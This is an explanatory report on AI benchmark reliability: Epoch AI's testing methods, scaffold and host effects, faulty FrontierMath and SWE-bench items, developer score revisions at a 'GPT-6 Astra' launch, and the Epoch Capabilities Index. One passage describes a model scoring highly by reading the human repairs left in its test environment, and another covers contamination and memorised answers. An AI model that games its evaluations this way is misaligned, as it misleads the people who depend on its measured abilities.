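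Four popular testing programs handle GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 questions, differently. Their default temperatures range from 0 to 1, and only some tell the model that it is a helpful assistant. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain the whole range, and repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much. Prompts may still have an effect, because a test this small could easily miss a difference of two or three points. But these results make the prompt an unlikely explanation for a large gap between two recent models on a simple test. The study also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores agreed with independent ones.

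Scaffolds affect scores much more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a downloadable Chinese model, by up to 15. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, describes a scaffold called SWE-Agent, which shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time, checks its edits for errors and gives it a tool for searching folders. A model that can't use the tools correctly fails the task even if it could have written the fix. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for one version of its R1 model with a scaffold called Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with tools from SWE-Agent.

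Some scaffolds also have the model write several repairs and then choose one. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three works is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. A scaffold that can select a working repair, for instance by running the program, therefore raises the score a lot without any change to the model, but costs about three times as much to run.

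The largest differences came from the companies that host models. Anyone with enough computers can host a downloadable model, and Epoch AI tested the same models through different hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart of 15 hosts for the Chinese model GLM-4.6, in which the model scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through two hosts and below 40% through two others.

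GLM-4.6 scored about half as well on a worse host because of hosting faults. Some hosts refused requests when they received too many, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times before marking it wrong, so a model that would have scored 80% would score 40% if half its answers never arrived. Some faults are harder to spot. Amazon's hosting service did not receive OpenRouter's setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

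Even the interface used to query a model can affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point gap in scores between its own interface and the commonly used one on tau-bench, a test in which a model deals with a simulated customer. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that it uses the older one, Chat Completions, for OpenAI's models, so its scores for them may be slightly low.

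The 40-point gap overstates the risk to the Hub's scores, because Epoch AI normally retries questions that hit technical errors until they run. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes some exceptions. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, or one problem out of 48, but eight of the 48 had connection errors. Epoch AI was in a hurry and scored those eight without retrying them, which usually meant a zero. Had Grok 4 solved all eight, it would have reached about 19%. The result shows that Grok 4 was not close to solving most of the problems, but it is too imprecise for a close comparison with another weak model.

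Hosts also had more trouble with new models than with established ones. Epoch AI often adds a model on the day of its release, when readers are most interested in the score and faults are most likely. A downloadable model's first-day score therefore deserves more caution than one measured a month later.

### One scaffold for everyone or the best for each

Because scaffolds affect scores so much, Epoch AI has to decide whether every model should use the same one. A common scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but it can understate what a model can do, since customers may use the model with better tools. Giving each model its best scaffold comes closer to measuring the most that AI can do, but then a higher score may come from the tools. Developers can also keep adjusting a scaffold until the score on one test rises, without making it better at other work.

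For SWE-bench Verified, the Hub reports results from a standard scaffold and, since February 2026, from Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the standard scaffold as a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. The model can run commands and edit files with either an Anthropic-style or an OpenAI-style tool. Epoch AI chose these tools because other developers often adopt them. The standard scaffold may still disadvantage a model trained with different tools.

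The common scaffold is the better choice for tracking progress over the years, provided it stays the same. But in February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the computing environment and the limits on text length, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and set its main chart to show only results from the new version. Otherwise, readers would have seen an apparent jump in AI ability that came from Epoch AI's software.

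A model can also find answers in its computing environment. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by reading the human repairs, which its test environment contained as part of each program's later history. Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. In theory this could move a score by up to 3.2 points, but Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect, since models had solved 11 of the 16 in other tests.

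### When the test is wrong

Many FrontierMath problems had errors in the question or the official answer, unlike the examples so far. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a May 2026 notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that the full review had found errors in 42% of problems. Of the original 350, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

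When the official answer to a question is wrong, a good model usually loses a point because the grader rejects its correct answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The errors would have become more misleading as models improved. If every faulty problem had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. Scores would have stopped rising there, and people might have mistaken the test's limit for a limit of AI. The best models were already close to that ceiling. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, both on the old version. Comparing that 38% with Fable 5's 88% shows a 50-point advance, but an unknown part of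 it came from fixing the questions.

Whether Epoch AI can correct an old score without running the model again depends on what was wrong. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The first had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, and five entries, all for versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, gained a point. The second had a mistake in the problem itself, so Epoch AI had to give models the corrected problem. It did this only for models that had scored above 10%.

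Epoch AI made a similar choice in November 2025, when it increased the amount of text models could use on FrontierMath tenfold because more and more of them were reaching the limit. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. This is sensible when resources are limited, since a weak model would probably gain little. But a long-term chart must then either mix old and new scores from different versions of the test or drop the old ones. Epoch AI keeps the old FrontierMath page online with a dated list of changes, so a careful user can at least tell which version produced a score.

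Epoch AI responded differently to problems with SWE-bench Verified, labelling the benchmark "Flawed" but leaving the scores up. It gives no reason next to the label, and the same page still cites its earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors. For that estimate, Brand and Denain checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gives 10%, which they meant as an upper limit.

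Later evidence suggests they were too optimistic. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three engineers checked each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the tasks they didn't review may also have faults.

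Most of the faulty tests required something that the task description didn't mention. In one, the grading program looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one fault in a mathematics program, but the grader checks whether three have been fixed. OpenAI had a possible motive for retiring the benchmark, since the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But these examples are public, and anyone who reads code can confirm them.

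OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the task descriptions. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. Contamination raises scores while unfair tests lower them, and the net effect is unknown.

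The tests can also be too easy to pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept into a program, reviewed repairs by five AI models and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. They covered only three of the benchmark's 12 programs, so the rate could be different for the rest. METR did not have to run the models itself because Epoch AI had published the repairs from its own runs as well as the total scores.

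### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, nearly half of it in October 2026. That is more than 95% of the value of the listed donations with a stated amount. Relying so heavily on one donor could influence which subjects the institute studies. It is less likely to affect whether one model beats another on a chemistry question, and the published logs would make such a bias hard to hide.

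The AI companies have a more direct interest in the scores. Epoch AI has done projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and does not list what they paid. It says it insists on control over what it publishes. The Grok 4 entry offers some support for this, since xAI paid for that evaluation and supplied computing credits, and Epoch AI published a score of 2%. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small stake in the industry's success.

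FrontierMath caused the most serious dispute over Epoch AI's independence. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems, owns them and can see most of the solutions. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. The Decoder reports that the connection became known when o3 set a new record on FrontierMath. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper but did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

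More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and according to The Decoder they had believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Epoch AI admitted that it should have informed the mathematicians more systematically. It could have told them that an AI company was paying, because the contract allowed it. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work, and to publish such agreements without being asked.

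Because OpenAI has access to the problems, it could train a model on them, though The Decoder reports a verbal agreement that it would not. Even if it keeps that agreement, it could test many versions of a model on the problems and release whichever did best, which other developers can't do. OpenAI can also publish FrontierMath scores from its own runs, as it did for o3. Epoch AI took no part in those runs and says that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch AI's because of a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different selection of problems.

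Epoch AI's main safeguard is to withhold some problems and solutions from OpenAI. For the old version, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237 of them. It had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, and had not seen the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do worse on the part that Epoch AI withheld.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting, which would mean that the model had become too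 closely adapted to the problems OpenAI had.

The Tier 4 results are evidence against a large unfair advantage, but a small one might not show up in this check. Because Epoch AI held back only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way. The held-back problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. Epoch AI could test for this by comparing the scores of other companies' models on the same two groups, since those companies have seen neither.

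OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath after the corrections, and Epoch AI lists the 2026 data audit among its projects for OpenAI. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems OpenAI commissioned and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Only 12 problems are public, so other mathematicians cannot check most of the 135 corrections.

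## The GPT-6 Astra launch: scores the developer publishes

Even when Epoch AI tests a new model on the day of its release, it covers only a few benchmarks that day. The developer usually publishes the longest list of scores, so reporters and record keepers copy from it. They can end up copying numbers that the developer later changes. OpenAI kept changing the numbers in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after the launch on 3 September 2026, and the Internet Archive saved several versions during that time.

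OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of results. They compare Astra with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often with models from Anthropic and Google.

### What changed after publication

OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark scores. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for Fortune and found that results on five benchmarks had changed. OpenAI then changed some of those results again.

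| Score | First version, 3 Sept. | Republished version, 3 Sept. | As Forlini reported, 4 Sept. | Copy of 5 Sept. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
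| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

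This is plausible for FrontierMath, where a few percentage points can mean one or two problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference website, the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, and the main scores leave out the two public ones. Each of the remaining 41 is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's score of 87.8% means it solved 36 problems and its score of 78% means it solved 32, a difference of four problems that moved it from above Sol to below.

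The 83% is harder to explain. It is also Sol's score in the next column, so either OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's score three times in two days or Forlini read the wrong column. The older Claude Fable 5's score also changed. On 5 September it was 87.8%, which agrees with the 88% that Epoch AI had measured, but by 10 September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed it as 90.2%, a difference of one more correct answer. OpenAI does not say on the page where it got the Claude scores for this test.

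The explanation works less well for the hallucination rate, which seems to measure how often a model makes false claims about its own abilities. If OpenAI had used a separate set of questions each time, a change from 4.2% to 2% would be within the usual 95% margin on a test of fewer than about 480 questions, but very unlikely to happen by chance on a test of several thousand. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI's technical document for Astra doesn't give the number of questions. Astra's and Sol's rates also fell and rose together, which suggests that OpenAI changed the test or the grading and then changed it back.

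OpenAI has given two accounts of Sol's score on its own version of ExploitBench, which asks models to write working attacks on 20 recent faults in the Chrome browser's software. It told Forlini that it might change the score from 11.5% back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. It did change the score back, but it now says in a footnote that the 5.5% is an artifact of a limit on the number of turns, which real customers would not face. Anyone who copies the table without the footnotes will therefore record a score that OpenAI considers too low. Astra scored 39%, about seven times Sol's lower score and about three and a half times its higher one.

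The revisions moved results in Astra's favor on three of the five benchmarks and against it on the other two. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the imbalance when it describes them as mostly favoring Astra. By 5 September the only changes left were a gain of 0.2 points for Astra and gains of 1.5 and 1.9 points for Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to inflate Astra's lead. But OpenAI's page did show the more flattering hallucination and FrontierMath figures when most readers could first open it.

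Forlini also writes that companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards rather than run the tests themselves. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical questions, is an exception. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used one of its own models, GPT-5.4, to grade the answers. The Claude scores are third-party because Anthropic did not measure them, but the tester was Anthropic's main competitor and had a stake in the result.

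### What a first-day copy would hold

A record keeper who copied the table at 2:23 p.m., when the Internet Archive first saved it, would have three scores that differ from the 5 September version, none by more than two points. OpenAI then withdrew that table and published another. A record keeper who copied the replacement at 5:20 p.m. would have five scores that differ from the 5 September version, including one for Fable 5.1 that is almost ten points too low.

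Both keepers would have met the usual standards, since each could give the source, the date and a link, but the link would now lead to different numbers. Such an entry can be checked only if the keeper saves a copy of the page and records the time as well as the date.

OpenAI added the footnote about ExploitBench but published no list of changes. Epoch AI keeps such a list for FrontierMath, and MLCommons keeps one for MLPerf. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes before a launch are common because the model, its settings and the grading are not yet final. He wants companies that revise a score to state what changed in the test. Such a statement would have helped here, because the archived copies show that the hallucination rate changed but not why.

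News reports can also preserve a temporary score. The Next Web wrote that Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score had "settled at 83%", but OpenAI's page had gone back to 87.8% by 5 September. Forlini gives Astra's score on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as 99.99%, while OpenAI and the benchmark's creators both give 99.9%.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the benchmark, ran the Astra test itself, so the 99.9% is a third-party score. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games.

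The difference comes from what the model retains between moves. A model normally generates private reasoning before each move. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's service kept the private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the conversation when it grew long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

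| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Runs with the adapter also cost less, because Astra did not have to work out each game repeatedly. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run without it cost $26,098.

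ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies because it gives every model the same plain interface. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, and now publishes both kinds of result.

For Astra, OpenAI lists only the 99.9% score, next to Standard-harness scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It says in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings, but not that the other models ran without them. On the Standard harness, Astra's lead is still very large, but it shrinks from 92 points to 55 over Sol and from 70 to about 33 over Opus 5. The Next Web admits that it printed the mixed comparison with Sol in its launch coverage.

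OpenAI had known for at least five weeks how much the two settings mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings on. Those scores don't belong in the September table, which uses a different set of games, but they show that Sol's 7.8% there is due in good part to the harness. The table nevertheless presents the whole difference between the two models' scores as Astra's improvement.

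OpenAI's objection to the official harness has some merit. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products do keep it, so a test that discards it understates the performance customers get. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

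The 99.9% is a legitimate score for Astra, but it needs to be compared with scores that rivals obtained with their own best settings, which could be much higher than those in OpenAI's table. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness that let Opus 5 clear every level. If Nvidia designed the harness for these games, Chollet's rule would exclude the result, but it still suggests that Opus 5's 30.2% also depends heavily on the harness used.

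The effort levels probably also explain why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score changed from 98.6% in a draft OpenAI sent reporters before the launch to 99.9% in the published table. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI notes below the table that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it seems to have replaced the result for one setting with the best result from all six.

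Taking the best of several runs raises a score even if the settings make no difference. If a model's score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation $\sigma$ around a true value $\mu$, the best of six runs will on average be

$$E[\max] \approx \mu + 1.27\,\sigma.$$

Reporting the best of six runs adds about two and a half points when the standard deviation is two points. Here it added at most 1.3 points. Reuel and Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score, and they told Forlini that a company can do it very quickly. It distorts a comparison most when one model gets six tries and another gets one.

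### How often developers' scores hold up

Researchers need many matched pairs of developers' and outsiders' scores, not just those from one launch, to tell whether developers generally exaggerate. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight companies and compared the published GPQA Diamond scores with its own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
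|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. The Mistral score isn't a true first-party score, because Mistral published none and Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. For the other seven, the average gap is

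$$\frac{1.2 + 1.7 - 0.2 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4}{7} \approx 1.1 \text{ points.}$$

If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0 (the square root of the sum of the seven squared standard errors, divided by seven), which gives a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 3.1. The data are therefore consistent with no exaggeration and with an average exaggeration of three points.

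Epoch AI's eight tests found no significant gaps, but such tests often miss small overstatements. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed about 5.3 points to be significant. If a company overstated its score by three points, the test would miss it about four times in five. Even if all seven companies had done so, there would be about an 18% chance that none of the tests would detect it.

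Epoch AI could have used a more sensitive test, because its standard error allows for chance in which questions were chosen, even though it and the developers used the same questions. The developer's score is higher in six of the seven comparisons, which would happen about 6% of the time if developers were as likely to score below Epoch AI as above it. This is weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher. Developers could get higher scores without dishonesty, because they know which prompt and settings suit their models, while Epoch AI uses the same ones for every model.

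Some gaps are much larger. Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten points above Epoch AI's score. Epoch AI's test would easily have detected that gap, but the comparison includes only one model per company, and Anthropic's was Opus 4.1. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, and said it had used "aggressive" amounts of computing. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that later third-party results were lower and that the 25% was probably an upper bound.

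*Close, But How Close?* is a larger study that collected matched pairs automatically, using a method described on a companion web page, *How We Built This*. The study combined 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, with 353 from Epoch AI's database and 2,315 that the website LLM Stats had collected from developers' announcements. Most of these scores could not be paired because only one source had a score for that model on that benchmark. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlap to be useful.

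Names differ between sources, so the researchers used a language model to identify which entries referred to the same model and the same test. They then graded each pair by whether the model, the benchmark and the method all matched. On average, developers reported slightly higher scores than outsiders measured. In the example on the page, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond for its model MiMo-V2-Flash, while Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. The researchers call this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall average.

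An average that small is good evidence against widespread large exaggeration on these 15 benchmarks, though gaps in opposite directions also cancel out. The treatment of outliers matters more, because a real exaggeration can look just like a typing error. The researchers flag a pair separately if its gap is more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's mean, so that typing errors don't distort the results. The gaps in Epoch AI's seven pairs have a standard deviation of about one point, so a similar rule would have set aside a ten-point gap like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

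The researchers list further problems. They used only one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to verify the matches. Their data end on 21 March 2026 and over-represent models that both developers and outsiders had reason to test. Their own audit found 27 faults in the method, including a bias towards reasoning models when choosing which version of a model to compare. Comparing matched pairs also can't detect contamination.

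### Accurate scores and selective tables

A developer can also mislead readers with correct scores by comparing results obtained with different methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while the other models in the comparison had not. When tested the same way as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption, much as it disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote.

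Few developers avoid this problem by testing every model in the same way. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on downloadable models, drawn at random from 64. In only eight of them had the developers re-run the competing models under one setup. Two language models classified the reports and a third settled their disagreements, so a few classifications may be wrong, but probably too few to change the finding that such re-runs are uncommon.

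Astra's table has similar differences within individual rows. On ExploitGym, another test of writing attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol, though it believes this made little difference. The scores listed for Fable in that row are from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. On a coding test called FrontierCode, Astra got extra instructions to avoid needless files and follow a project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not tune these instructions for the test.

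Readers have more trouble correcting for the choice of tests. In the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, only 55 of the 231 benchmarks appeared in announcements from three or more developers. AIME 2025, the most popular benchmark, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most popular in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. If companies chose benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and both include the fifteenth most popular benchmark about 3% of the time.

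The same test can also appear under different headings. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. Companies also cited Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, after faults in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the announcements that cited the test came out after that.

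OpenAI made comparison easier than most developers do by printing rivals' scores in 27 of its 40 rows. Astra leads in 21 of those, ties in one and trails in five, including Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% against Fable 5.1's 65%, and the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis, where it scored 61.2 against 65.7. OpenAI published that index score itself, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Artificial Analysis findings as contradicting OpenAI's results.

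However, some bad results appear only in outside tests. Live Science and The Next Web report that Astra did worse than Sol in Artificial Analysis's tests of workplace tasks, customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI's table has no separate row for any of these tests. Its two rows on long documents come from a benchmark that OpenAI created, on which Astra scored 100% and 96.3%, far above Sol. Both sets of results may well be accurate, because the tests measure different things, but someone who read only OpenAI's page would think that Astra was better than Sol at every kind of task involving long documents.

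Choosing which benchmarks to publish can make a company's model look better than an equally good rival. Suppose a company tests both models on 20 benchmarks, and the differences between their scores average zero, with a standard deviation of five points. If the company publishes only the ten benchmarks on which its own model does best relative to the rival, its average published lead will be about $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ points. A study of matched pairs would still find an average gap of zero.

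Four points is several times the average exaggeration in either study of matched pairs. A record keeper who copies a developer's table copies this selection too, and can offset it only by running other tests or finding someone who has. Neither helps with tests that a company keeps private, and at least nine of the rows in Astra's table come from OpenAI's internal tests. One of them is the hallucination rate that OpenAI halved and then restored, and no outsider can determine which figure was right.

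## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one number from an incomplete table

Selective disclosure is hard to notice partly because nobody has a complete set of scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from Epoch AI's database for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The database had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19%.

Two models can be compared directly only on tests that have been run on both, and new models are rarely run on old tests. Even a shared test can't distinguish two models if it is saturated or so hard that both fail. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the same work, points out that models now go quickly from failing a test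 to saturating it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that haven't all taken the same tests by linking them through the tests they share. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show roughly how much harder the hard test is. Epoch AI can then place all three on one scale.

### From scores to a scale

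The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the index, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a coding test, and ARC-AGI, an earlier test related to the puzzle games in the Astra launch, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

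Nobody knows any of these values beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them all together from the scores. In the original version, Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval.

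The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a rise from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, but a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

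Epoch AI adjusts some scores before calculating the index, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. It rescales scores so that random guessing earns zero, which turns 93% on a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond into about 91%. It also raises scores on tests with known errors. Since 43% of the problems in the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 were faulty, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% becomes about 88%. If a model has several scores on one test, from different hosts or reasoning settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. This keeps a bad host from lowering a downloadable model's score, but it favors models tested many times.

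A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to get an index. Scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence because small errors in them have large effects on the capability estimate. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 51% implies a capability gain of 0.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% implies a gain of 0.70. A new model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would have no index until it had scores from harder tests.

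Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the original paper and employed two of its five authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is still an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the calculation with different benchmarks.

### What a missing score does

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 1. A model scores 65% on the first and 60% on the second. Rearranging the formula gives the capability that each score implies:

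$$C = 0 + \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62, \qquad C = 1 + \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 1.41.$$

The average is 1.01. If the developer publishes only the second score, the estimate rises to 1.41, because the withheld score, 65% on the easy test, was the worse result despite being the higher percentage.

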